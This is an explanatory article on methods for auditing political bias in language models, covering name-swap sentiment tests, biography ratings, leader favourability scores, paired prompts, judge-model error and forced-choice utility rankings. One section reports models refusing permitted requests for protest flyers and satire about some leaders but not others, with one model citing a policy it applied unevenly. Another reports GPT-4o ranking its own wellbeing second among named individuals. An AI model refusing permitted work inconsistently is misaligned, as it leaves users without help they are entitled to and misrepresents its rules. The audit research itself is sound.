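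The pattern varied by task. On policy intent, far-right politicians averaged −0.131 against +0.017 for everyone else, because the models more readily attributed their policies to populism or lobbying. On leadership, far-right politicians scored slightly above the rest (+0.017 against −0.003). The audit does not explain this reversal, but an auditor who had tested only leadership would have got the direction of the political difference wrong. Leadership also had the widest gender gap, with women receiving all ten of the highest scores.

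The researchers compared languages, models and prompts by averaging the absolute values of the scores, including those for countries and companies. The average was 0.203 in English, 0.088 in Russian and 0.085 in Chinese. Larger models averaged 0.105 and smaller ones 0.076. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average from 0.074 to 0.092, and using numbers as labels raised it from 0.076 to 0.088. Instruction-tuned models had smaller scores than base models. None of these changes altered which groups came out ahead.

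Because every sentence is normalised to a spread of 1 in every model and language, a higher average shows that names shift the probabilities more consistently from one sentence to the next, not that they shift them further. A large model could have a higher average than a small one and still change fewer labels. Measuring the raw size of the effect requires a measure without this normalisation, such as the one used in the 2025 audit.

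For little-known politicians, part of the score may reflect their first names rather than their politics. When the researchers compared the full pattern of answers for each pair of politicians, the most similar pairs tended to share a first name. In English, the closest pair was Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. Such pairs were often more alike than members of the same party. When a model has no information about a local candidate, its answers apparently depend on its associations with a name like "Piotr" or "Brian". An audit of a local election should therefore include a few unrelated people with the same first names as the candidates.

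### The 2025 audit and its measure of inconsistency

In their earlier audit, Elbouanani and colleagues used real sentences from European news articles, 150 for each of the three sentiment labels. They wrote a male and a female version of every sentence so that the pronouns would fit. With 1,319 names, seven models and six languages (English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese), this produced nearly 25 million labels. They recorded only the label the model chose, and measured how much the labels for one sentence varied with the name:

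IC = (1/m) × Σ H(i), where H(i) = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

IC stands for inconsistency, m is the number of sentences, and p(l) is the share of names that receive label l in sentence i. H is the entropy, a standard measure of how mixed the labels are. If all 1,319 names get the same label, H is 0. If 90% get "neutral" and 10% get "negative", H is 0.47. If the three labels are equally common, H is 1.58, its maximum.

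Entropy, unlike the name score, counts changed labels directly, but it does not show which way the labels changed or for whom. H would still be 0.47 if the 10% had received "positive" instead, or if they were every member of one party rather than a random mixture of people. The researchers therefore also averaged the sentiment for each politician and each political group. Left, centre-left and centrist politicians generally received more positive labels than right-wing and far-right ones, and the differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages. Larger models showed bigger differences than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Llama 3 8B showed no significant penalty for far-right politicians in Arabic, but the 70-billion-parameter version did.

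The lowest individual scores were much further from zero than the highest. The highest were those of the Italian anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone (+0.14), John F. Kennedy (+0.13) and Ardern (+0.12). The lowest were those of Adolf Hitler (−0.81), Heinrich Himmler (−0.55), the British far-right politician Nick Griffin (−0.36) and Joseph Stalin (−0.34). Le Pen scored −0.28 and Trump −0.23. Trump's −0.87 from 2026 can't be compared with Hitler's −0.81 from 2025, because the 2026 figure is in standard deviations, the 2025 figure is an average of sentiment labels, and the two are based on different lists of people.

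### Whether artificial sentences can replace real ones

Real sentences are hard to use in a name swap because many of them reveal who they are about. In 2025, researchers had to discard a sentence about Angela Merkel's coalition talks with Germany's Social Democrats and another that introduced Christine Lagarde as director of the IMF. Artificial sentences avoid this problem, but models might treat them differently from ordinary prose.

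The 2026 audit checked this on text from four existing collections: news articles, political tweets, financial news and fact-checked statements. The researchers removed the original name from each text, had GPT-5.1 write a parallel set of artificial sentences, and calculated the name scores from both sets. They did this for seven models in three languages. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 for politicians in news sentences and from 0.59 to 0.95 for the tweets. The lowest correlation overall was 0.57, for one model on fact-checked statements in English.

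These high correlations make it unlikely that the main pattern comes from GPT-5.1's writing style. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores. It could be 0.98 even if names had half as much influence in real text. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove details such as gender, places and specific policies, which made them more like the artificial ones. The political part of the check covered only sentiment and stance (whether a text is for or against someone). Leadership, policy intent and misconduct had no real-text counterpart, so the case for using artificial sentences in those tasks rests on analogy.

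### When a name is legitimate evidence

The most serious objection to name swaps is that some sentences are more believable about one person than about another. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, noting that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same sentiment score. The 2025 audit's selection rules were meant to exclude such cases but missed some. In one sentence that passed, somebody recommended closer ties between Mussolini and Hitler. The sentence becomes absurd when Jacinda Ardern replaces Mussolini, and a model that changes its label may only be reacting to the absurdity.

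Whether a sentence reads as praise can depend on the name in it. An informed reader would suspect sarcasm in "Nobody has done more for press freedom than Marta Ilves", because Ilves, the imaginary prime minister, jailed two newspaper editors. That reader could reasonably label the sentence negative, even though the same words would be a compliment with another leader's name.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, shows how much influence a name can properly have. For two labels A and B,

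odds of A over B = (odds from the name alone) × (how many times likelier the text is if A is right)

Suppose a model must judge whether a senator's conduct requires investigation or was a minor lapse. Before it reads the text, the odds of "requires investigation" are 3 to 1 for Renn, because of his bribery conviction, and 1 to 1 for Ingrid Halloway. If the text fits both labels equally well, the probability of "requires investigation" stays at 75% for Renn and 50% for Halloway, and the difference is defensible. But suppose the text reports that auditors went through every account and found one late form, which might be a thousand times more likely for a minor lapse. The probabilities then fall to about 0.3% and 0.1%, so the name hardly matters. A model that treats the two senators very differently on this second text is giving the name too much weight.

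The test therefore depends on how clear the sentences are, and in the 2026 audit they were not equally clear. The models' average F1 score was 0.84 on policy intent, 0.77 on sentiment, 0.55 on misconduct and 0.47 on leadership. One leadership sentence describes a politician who spends an afternoon listening to residents at a town hall and proposing solutions. It is obviously favourable, but it could be rated as either "good" or "excellent" leadership, and the name may affect which rating a model chooses. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the sentences were unclear, since models can misread clear ones, but the leadership and misconduct results deserve less confidence than the other two.

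On the other hand, the penalty for far-right politicians was large on policy intent, where the models were most accurate. That is difficult to attribute to vague sentences. A politician's record is real evidence about his intentions, but these sentences were supposed to make the intention plain, and the high accuracy suggests that most of them did.

Yeste and colleagues' results give some idea of how much an implausible name can add to the effect. A post that speaks for the government is plausible from Sánchez, the prime minister, but not from either of his rivals. By a simple keyword count, at least 46% of the posts were implausible under one or more of the three names. When a post carried its true author's name, support fell by 0.07 to 0.09, depending on how the researchers had described the invented people. When the name was implausible, support fell by 0.15 to 0.23. The comparison is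 rough because the groups contain different posts, but a mismatch between name and text may account for half or more of the effect in the worst cases. It cannot account for all of it, because support also fell under the true authors' names.

In an earlier experiment, people coded statements by Austrian parties, some with the party's name attached. The name changed their decisions only for the Greens and the far-right FPÖ. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeated the exercise with language models, whose decisions also changed for the two large parties nearer the centre, the centre-left SPÖ and the centre-right ÖVP. The models judged statements more positive when the Greens or the SPÖ were named, and more negative when the ÖVP or the FPÖ were. The human coders' decisions were not necessarily correct, but the result suggests that the models relied on party names in cases where people found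 the text sufficient.

An auditor can deal with most of this before running the test. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect a correct answer, under a policy they had developed with experts in the relevant fields. An auditor can do the same for names. As a stricter safeguard, the auditor can have several people label each sentence with the name hidden and keep only the sentences on which they all agree. If changing the name still changes the model's answers, legitimate evidence is unlikely to explain the difference.

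### Closed models and free text

All 16 models in the 2026 audit are open-weight and came out between December 2023 and April 2025. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because hundreds of millions of paid queries would have cost too much. The 2025 audit included one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which showed the same general pattern. In the voting test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini consistently gave motions less support when they carried a right-wing party's name. That model is now old, so these audits provide little evidence about the systems behind the leading chatbots of late 2026, but they give no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

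If a closed model doesn't provide its label probabilities, an auditor can estimate them by asking the same question many times. With 100 repetitions, the estimate of a probability near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and reducing that to half a point takes 10,000 repetitions. A manageable number of repetitions is therefore enough to detect a large shift, but detecting small ones requires averaging over many sentences.

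The other gap is free text. Both audits asked for a single label on a single sentence, and Elbouanani and colleagues warn against extending their findings to longer documents or open-ended writing. Demir and colleagues similarly note that tests with a fixed set of answers cannot detect differences that appear only in a written response. A model might label the harbour sentence positive for both senators, so a name swap on labels would find no difference, but then write in a summary that Halloway "got the harbour reopened" and that it "reopened during Renn's term".

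## Comparing what models write about different people

To measure how a model writes about different people, an auditor has it write about each of them and then scores each text. This is harder than swapping names because two people have done different things, so the texts about them differ in content as well as tone. A person or a program also has to read thousands of texts.

### Describing first, rating afterwards

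The largest study of this kind is the one of 3,991 political figures mentioned earlier, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues avoided asking models for their opinions, because the answers change with the wording and such questions are unlike what users normally ask.

The researchers first gave the model a plain request for a description, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said only that someone had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive". In the published example, Claude chose "neutral". The researchers also checked each description against the person's Wikipedia summary, so that describing someone else with the same name would not count as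 hostility.

Everyone on the list was born after 1850 and has a Wikipedia article in all six official languages of the United Nations. Nineteen models wrote about them in whichever of the six languages they supported. The researchers tagged each person with political positions, such as being for or against the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags.

The models' ratings depended on the language of the request. In Chinese, models gave relatively high ratings to people who support the Chinese state and low ones to its critics. In Russian, they tended to favour critics of the West. The developer's location also affected the ratings, and the two effects added up. The researchers compared Chinese models writing in Chinese with American models writing in English. The people the American models rated much higher were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human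 rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini wrote more warmly about people with progressive tags, and xAI's Grok about people with tags for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

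These results are relative because the researchers subtracted the average for each tag. A model may rate someone higher than other models do and still rate that person poorly. The researchers decline to call any of the models biased, since that would require a neutral point to measure from. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

The method's main weakness is that each model rates its own descriptions and can see the person's name while doing so. Since a name alone can change the label a model gives a text, a low rating may mean that the description is cold or that the model rated a fair description too harshly. An auditor can separate the two by removing the names and having every model rate every description. If they all rate Gemini's description of a person as unusually warm, the description itself is warm.

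### When the people have different records

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used a separate judge model, which is a language model that rates another model's text. He had chatbots write about 290 public figures, including American presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, as well as leaders of other Western countries. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then scored the sentiment towards each person as −1, 0 or 1. The chatbots wrote more positively about figures left of centre than about those right of centre, and their sentiment towards the right-of-centre group also varied more. (Base models showed a much smaller difference in the same direction.)

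The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published Rozado's report. That is a reason to read the method closely, but not to dismiss the result, which is in the same direction as the results of the name swaps by Elbouanani and colleagues. The judge model, gpt-4o-mini, is a more specific concern because it favoured left-wing and centrist politicians in their 2025 test. Some of the difference Rozado measured may therefore come from how gpt-4o-mini judged the text, and it is not possible to tell how much from his figures.

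A larger problem is that the people have different records. Suppose that two parties each have 100 senators, and that 10 of Party A's and 20 of Party B's have criminal convictions. A model's texts average −0.5 for senators with a conviction and +0.3 for the rest, whatever their party. The party averages are then

A: 0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.22

B: 0.20 × (−0.5) + 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.14

Party A's average is 0.08 higher, even though the model treated senators with the same record the same way. Equal averages can also mislead. If the model were more lenient with Party B's offenders and averaged −0.1 for them, both parties would average 0.22 and the audit would not detect the leniency.

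A difference in average sentiment therefore shows that readers will get a better impression of one group, which may matter in itself. It does not show whether the model is unfair, the groups' records differ, or the press has covered them differently. To help separate these explanations, the auditor can compare people with similar records, such as the senators who all had convictions. The auditor can also score facts and wording separately, because a biography that reports a bribe in neutral language contains the same fact as one that calls it "shameless".

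### Rating world leaders

Records differ most of all among heads of government. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, put 39 questions about each leader of 197 countries to eight models. They adapted the questions from opinion polls, asking for example whether the model approves of the leader's handling of the economy, or whether thinking about the leader typically evokes fear. The models had to answer on a four-point scale with no middle option. The researchers converted each answer x, from 1 to 4, with

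s = (x − 2.5) / 1.5

and averaged the 39 results into a FavScore between −1 and 1. They then grouped the leaders by political system, using the classification of the V-Dem Institute, which studies democracy.

| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Democratic leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
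| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | +0.19 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | +0.28 | +0.31 |

Every model rated democratic leaders higher on average in both languages. A typical gap in English was 0.15, equivalent to answering about nine of the 39 questions one step more favourably. In Mandarin, the gap was smaller for six of the eight models and slightly larger for Gemini and Grok.

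All eight models scored authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, but six of them also scored democratic leaders higher. Ministral's scores rose by more than 0.3 for both groups, which looks more like a general difference in how it answers surveys in Mandarin than a change in how it rates these 197 leaders in particular. Auditors comparing languages therefore learn more from the gap between the groups than from the level of the scores. The figures for Claude and Grok are less reliable because those models often refused to answer.

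The same models were less consistent when the question was not openly political. When asked to name a role model for each of 222 nationalities, they named political figures 38% of the time in English, and about 36% of those figures were authoritarian. In Mandarin the shares were 45% and 42%. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. When the researchers added a definition of "role model" that stressed good conduct, such answers became less common but did not disappear. The original answers may partly reflect a reading of "role model" as someone important.

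Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, tested whether models favour the leader of the country where their developer is based. In March 2025, they had four models rate six leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still, so whether it "favours" Xi depends on whether the comparison is with other models or with other leaders. Mistral, from France, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok gave Volodymyr Zelenskyy high ratings while Elon Musk, who owns its developer, was publicly criticising him.

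Language also affected the ratings here, with DeepSeek rating Xi higher in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in English. Overall, the evidence is weak for a general home-country preference and moderate for a Chinese exception.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether favourable opinions make a model more likely to accept false claims. They instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a particular opinion of a leader, then asked how far the models agreed with false claims. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. This shows that a model can play an admirer consistently, but it is weaker evidence that a model's own ratings affect which claims it accepts, because the study did not vary those ratings.

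### Why models rate authoritarian leaders low but refuse to criticise them

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) seems to contradict the FavScore results. The Board rules on Meta's content decisions and gets its funding from a trust that Meta paid into, though it says Meta had no role in the research. In March 2026 it asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. The models refused 34% of the requests about the five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of those about the five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The requests came from Australia, where none of those laws apply.

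Those percentages cover offices, institutions and governments as well as named people, but the flyers about individual leaders show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It wrote none of the five against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. When it refused, it sometimes cited a policy against such material about any political leader, but it did not apply that policy to Trump. Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer about Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose country is in the restrictive group, and none about King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia. Grok 4 Fast never refused a flyer.

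The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because each group has only five places. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.

A model can give a leader a low rating and still refuse to criticise them. FavScore measures how a model rates a leader when it has to give a rating, whereas the flyers measure whether it will help someone attack that leader. The Board also asked models for opinions, and some of those results resemble FavScore's. When the models answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in the permissive group. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the authorities in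 the restrictive group. Their explanations mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% of such answers about the permissive group. A model's stated reasons don't reliably show what caused its answer, but the pattern suggests caution more than admiration.

Caution does not explain everything. The two DeepSeek models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese, and across all the opinion questions about China their answers were favourable 84% and 100% of the time. For Turkey, one of them was favourable only 2% of the time. The studies also cover different leaders. FavScore averages scores for the leaders of 197 countries, so a few leaders whom a model treats with unusual care hardly affect the mean.

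An auditor should report ratings and refusals separately, because a combined score could make a model look even-handed when it rates a leader harshly but refuses to help that leader's critics.

### Predicting an opinion and holding one

A model can be wrong about a politician's popularity without favouring the politician. Parikh and colleagues used an archive of model answers from the 2024 US presidential campaign. Almost every day, several models predicted what percentage of voters would say in an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, and what percentage would say the same of Donald Trump. The researchers compared the predictions of nine versions of these models with five real polls.

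All nine models overestimated Harris's favourability by 10 to 40 percentage points. The median prediction was about 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%, while the polls showed voters almost evenly divided. For Trump, the errors were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and the predictions were too high compared with three polls and too low compared with the other two. Giving the models web search did not remove the error.

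Parikh and colleagues point out that these are beliefs about the public, and that a model may just be reproducing skewed training data. Trump had been prominent in politics for a decade, whereas Harris became a candidate only months before the election, so the models had less information about her. The averages leave out models that refused to predict, and the remaining models may be unusually confident.

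The difference matters because a prediction has a right answer. In the imaginary country, 41% of voters view Ingrid Halloway favourably, so a model that predicts 60% is wrong by 19 points, whether its biography of her is warm or cold. The auditor has to request a biography to find out how warmly the model writes about her. If the politicians whose popularity a model overestimates also tend to get warmer biographies, slanted training text becomes a more likely explanation for both.

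Survey questions such as those behind FavScore fall somewhere in between. When a model is asked whether it approves of a leader, it may answer as a typical writer in the language of the question would, which is close to a prediction. This could explain part of the change between English and Mandarin. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the cause may be state-aligned training text or translation, but these explanations can't be separated using their data.

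### Paired prompts and refusals

Paired prompts are two requests that differ only in the person named, such as "Write a poem praising Ingrid Halloway" and the same request for Tobias Renn. The auditor compares the responses for warmth, detail and whether the model did what the user wanted. Because the user has already set the tone, differences between the two people's records justify less difference in the poems than they would in biographies. Renn's bribery conviction would justify a colder biography, but it hardly justifies a half-hearted poem, since readers don't expect a poem of praise to be balanced.

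Adding the opposite request can help distinguish favouritism from familiarity. If the model praises Halloway warmly and mocks her gently, but praises Renn coolly and mocks him harshly, it probably favours her. If both of Renn's poems are livelier, the model may just know more about him.

A refusal is also a result. When a model writes Halloway's poem but declines to write Renn's, there is no second text to score, but an auditor who drops the pair loses the clearest difference in the data. Some refusals are hard to spot because the model appears to comply. The Oversight Board therefore counted a satirical limerick as a refusal if it contained nothing negative about its target. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had a judge model read 500 of each model's explanations to check whether each one actually took a position or hedged.

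The two best-known company tests use related ideas but deal mainly with political issues rather than named people. Anthropic has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. Its test pairs requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, the model argues that the Affordable Care Act, an American health law, strengthens healthcare, and then argues that the law weakens it. The main score reflects whether both answers are equally detailed and engaged. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

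Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes a test set that combines common tasks with political topics. A high score is good evidence that a model will argue both for and against a health law, but the model could still write better poems for one senator than for another.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) also covers realistic text conversations with ChatGPT, without web search. AINews' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* lists the evaluation's main subjects as government and institutions, culture and identity, public services, and the economy. Questions about government may well name politicians, but none of these categories is for comparing one person with another. Two of the five kinds of bias that OpenAI grades, belittling the user's view and inflaming it, concern the user. An auditor of differential regard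 can borrow both companies' grading methods but will need to write new prompts.

### Errors by the judge model

Nearly all of these studies rely on judge models, because people cannot read tens of thousands of texts. A judge's accuracy depends on the task, and detecting refusals is fairly easy. The Oversight Board's classifier agreed with human reviewers on 380 of 390 answers, and its errors were not concentrated in any model or country.

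Even-handedness is harder to grade. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts that Claude had already graded. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, which had the lowest score in the published ranking. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether a judge accepts such an answer depends on whether it grades tone or task completion, so its instructions need to specify which counts.

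Using several judges helps, within limits. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared their judge's decisions about role models with those of three other models. The agreement was about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But models that learned from similar text may share a bias and so make the same mistakes. Human ratings of a sample, made with the names hidden, are a better check. Hiding the name is not always enough, because a poem about reopening the harbour still reveals who it is about.

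### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks a model for 440 pairs of poems, each with one poem praising Halloway and one praising Renn. In 40 pairs, the model writes only one of the poems, the one about Halloway 36 times and the one about Renn 4 times. For the other 400 pairs, a judge model reads both poems with the names removed and picks the warmer one. The auditor alternates the order of the poems because language models can prefer an option for its position. The judge picks the poem about Halloway in 232 of the 400 pairs, or 58%.

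The standard error of a share p in n independent pairs is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 63%. If the model had no preference, a result at least this far from 50% would turn up in about one audit in 700. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The 58% excludes refusals. Counting each refusal as a win for the senator who got a poem raises Halloway's share to 268 of 440, or 61%. Reporting the 58% alongside the number of refusals, 36 for Renn and 4 for Halloway, is clearer because a reader may think a missing poem is much worse than a slightly less warm one.

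Errors by the judge can push the result either way. If the judge picks the wrong poem in a share e of pairs, regardless of whose it is, then

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If e is 10%, a true share of 60% appears as 58%, so random errors make a preference look smaller than it is. Errors in one direction are worse because they can make a preference appear where there is none. Suppose the model has no preference, but the judge wrongly gives Halloway 16% of the pairs that Renn should have won and never errs the other way. Halloway then gets 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 58%. A sample of human ratings will show which way the errors go if the auditor counts the errors separately for each senator.

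The standard error also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor wrote 20 differently worded requests and ran each one 20 times, poems from the same request will resemble each other. With m runs per request and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of pairs is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For ρ = 0.2 this is 400 / 4.8, or about 83. The standard error grows to 5.4 points and the interval runs from 47% to 69%, which includes an even split. Writing more requests is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones.

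The share also measures only how often Halloway's poem is warmer, not by how much, so the auditor should have the judge rate each poem's warmth too. Even 4,000 pairs wouldn't show how the model treats the senators' parties, because the test includes only one person from each.

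## Asking models to choose between people

Counting which senator gets the warmer poem shows how often a model favours one, but not how strongly. Forced choices, which rule out a neutral answer, can help measure the strength. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used thousands of forced choices to estimate how much benefit to one person a model treats as equal to a given benefit to another. Their figures for famous people differ by many orders of magnitude. The ranking is more reliable than the size of the figures, and neither is much use for predicting how a model will act.

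### From single choices to utilities

Each prompt describes two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ends with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only A or B. For the imaginary senators, option A might be that Ingrid Halloway gains 10 quality-adjusted life years, and option B that Tobias Renn does. A quality-adjusted life year is one year in full health, or a longer period in poorer health that counts as equivalent.

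Mazeika and colleagues put each question to the model 20 times, 10 times with the options in each order, because many models tend to pick one answer letter more than the other. If the model picks Halloway in 17 of the 20 answers, the observed preference for her is 85%.

The next step turns these percentages into utilities. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, a statistical method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies a little each time the question comes up, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The option that happens to have the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability that x beats y is then

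P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance into a probability. Suppose Halloway's 10 years have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and Renn's have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 1, and so is the square root, so the model should pick Halloway with probability Φ(1), or 84%. In practice the calculation runs the other way. A program starts from the observed percentages and adjusts all the means and standard deviations until the predictions match them as closely as possible.

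The main experiment had 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. These make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to test, so the researchers tested 8,965, concentrating on pairs whose utilities looked close and on outcomes with few comparisons so far. They then checked the fit on pairs they had left out. Utilities fitted to the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the preferred option 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. The largest models contradicted themselves, by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the triples tested.

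A good fit shows that the answers follow a consistent order, but not why they do or whether a different kind of question would produce the same order.

### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare amounts, the researchers vary the number of units in each option. The model might choose between 10 years for Halloway and 30 for Renn, then between 10 and 100. For each person, they fit a curve to the utilities of the different amounts:

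U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of units and ln is the natural logarithm. The height b is the utility of a single unit, because ln 1 = 0. The slope a measures how strongly utility depends on the amount. With this curve, going from 1 year to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100.

The exchange rate comes from finding the amounts at which two people's utilities are equal. Setting Halloway's curve (H) equal to Renn's (R) gives

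a(H) ln N(H) + b(H) = a(R) ln N(R) + b(R)

If both curves have the same slope a, this simplifies to

N(R) / N(H) = exp([b(H) − b(R)] / a)

A result of 4 means that one year for Halloway has the same fitted utility as four years for Renn. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of years. For example, if the heights are equal and the slopes are 1 for Halloway and 0.5 for Renn, one year for her equals one year for him, but 10 years for her equal 100 for him. Mazeika and colleagues combine calculations in both directions so that the rates are reciprocal, and state everyone's rate relative to one reference.

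### What GPT-4o's choices implied about individuals

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4o's choices about the wellbeing of specific individuals. Malala Yousafzai came highest and Vladimir Putin lowest. From top to bottom, the order was:

1. Malala Yousafzai
2. GPT-4o itself
3. a middle-class American
4. Bernie Sanders
5. Beyoncé
6. Oprah Winfrey
7. Geoffrey Hinton
8. Joe Biden
9. Paris Hilton
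10. another AI agent
11. Donald Trump
12. Elon Musk
13. Vladimir Putin

The exchange rates are plotted on a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. Like a name score, the ranking describes the model, not the people. If a user asks directly, the same model may answer that it does not rank people.

The second place needs particular caution because the option for GPT-4o itself said "you", which a model may not take to mean an AI. In a smaller rerun with GPT-4o-mini, life years were worth much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and less still when the option described the same assistant without the word "you". Wording can matter for people too, since the same man can be labelled "Senator Renn" or "Tobias Renn, convicted of bribery in office".

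GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old. Forced-choice studies published in 2026 cover groups, policies, tasks, values and types of people, such as athletes and executives. There seems to be no comparable ranking of named individuals for a current model. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as models get larger, so other large models of that period might have ranked these people similarly, but we can't assume that today's models do.

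### Why the ratios become so large

The exponential in the exchange-rate formula turns modest differences in utility into very large ratios. Suppose the curves for Halloway and Renn have the same slope, and Halloway's is 2.3 higher. If the slope is 1, one year for her equals exp(2.3), or about 10, years for him. If the slope is 0.25, one year for her equals exp(2.3/0.25) = exp(9.2), or about 10,000, years for him.

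In every row of the table below, the gap between the two senators is 2.3 and each option has a standard deviation of 1, so the model picks Halloway over Renn about 95% of the time when both would get the same number of years. The rows differ only in how sensitive the model is to the number of years.

| Slope a | Chance of picking 10 years over 1 year for the same person | Years for Renn equal to one for Halloway | Effect on the rate of an error of 0.3 in the gap |
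|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10 | × or ÷ 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 100 | × or ÷ 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 66% | 10,000 | × or ÷ 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 10 billion | × or ÷ 20 |

In the last row, the number of years has almost no effect on the model's choices. This model is no harsher towards Renn than the one in the first row, but its exchange rate is a billion times as high. An extreme ratio can therefore mean that the name affected the model's choices and the amount hardly did.

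Something like this probably happened in the ranking of individuals. In their robustness checks, Mazeika and colleagues report utilities from about −3 to 3, so the gap between two utilities can hardly exceed 6. If the utilities for individuals had a similar range, a ratio of a million would require a slope of about 0.43 or less.

Very large rates also describe benefits that nobody could receive, such as 10,000 more years of life, so the fitted curve has to extend far beyond any realistic choice. The same rate equates a year for Renn with 53 minutes for Halloway, and a model's choices about 53 minutes of good health are probably not stable.

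Taking the mean makes the problem worse. If three estimates of a rate are 100, 10,000 and 10 billion, their mean is over 3 billion, but their median is 10,000. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports medians for this reason. It estimates how much payoff a model will give up for an environmental benefit or a change in inequality, and these rates are not finite if the model gives the payoff no weight. Similarly, an exchange rate between people has no finite value when the slope is zero and the heights differ.

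### What the model takes the question to mean

A model asked which state of the world is preferable can interpret the question in at least two ways. It could consider whom it would help if it could help only one person, or which of two pieces of news would be better to hear. These interpretations can lead to different answers even if the model has no favourites. For example, news that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is plainly good, but the same news about someone in the United States is more ambiguous because it may mean that malaria is spreading there.

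The second reading is especially hard to rule out for heads of government. Ten more healthy years for a leader could also mean ten more years in office, which would affect millions of other people. A model may choose against the leader because of those effects rather than the leader's own wellbeing.

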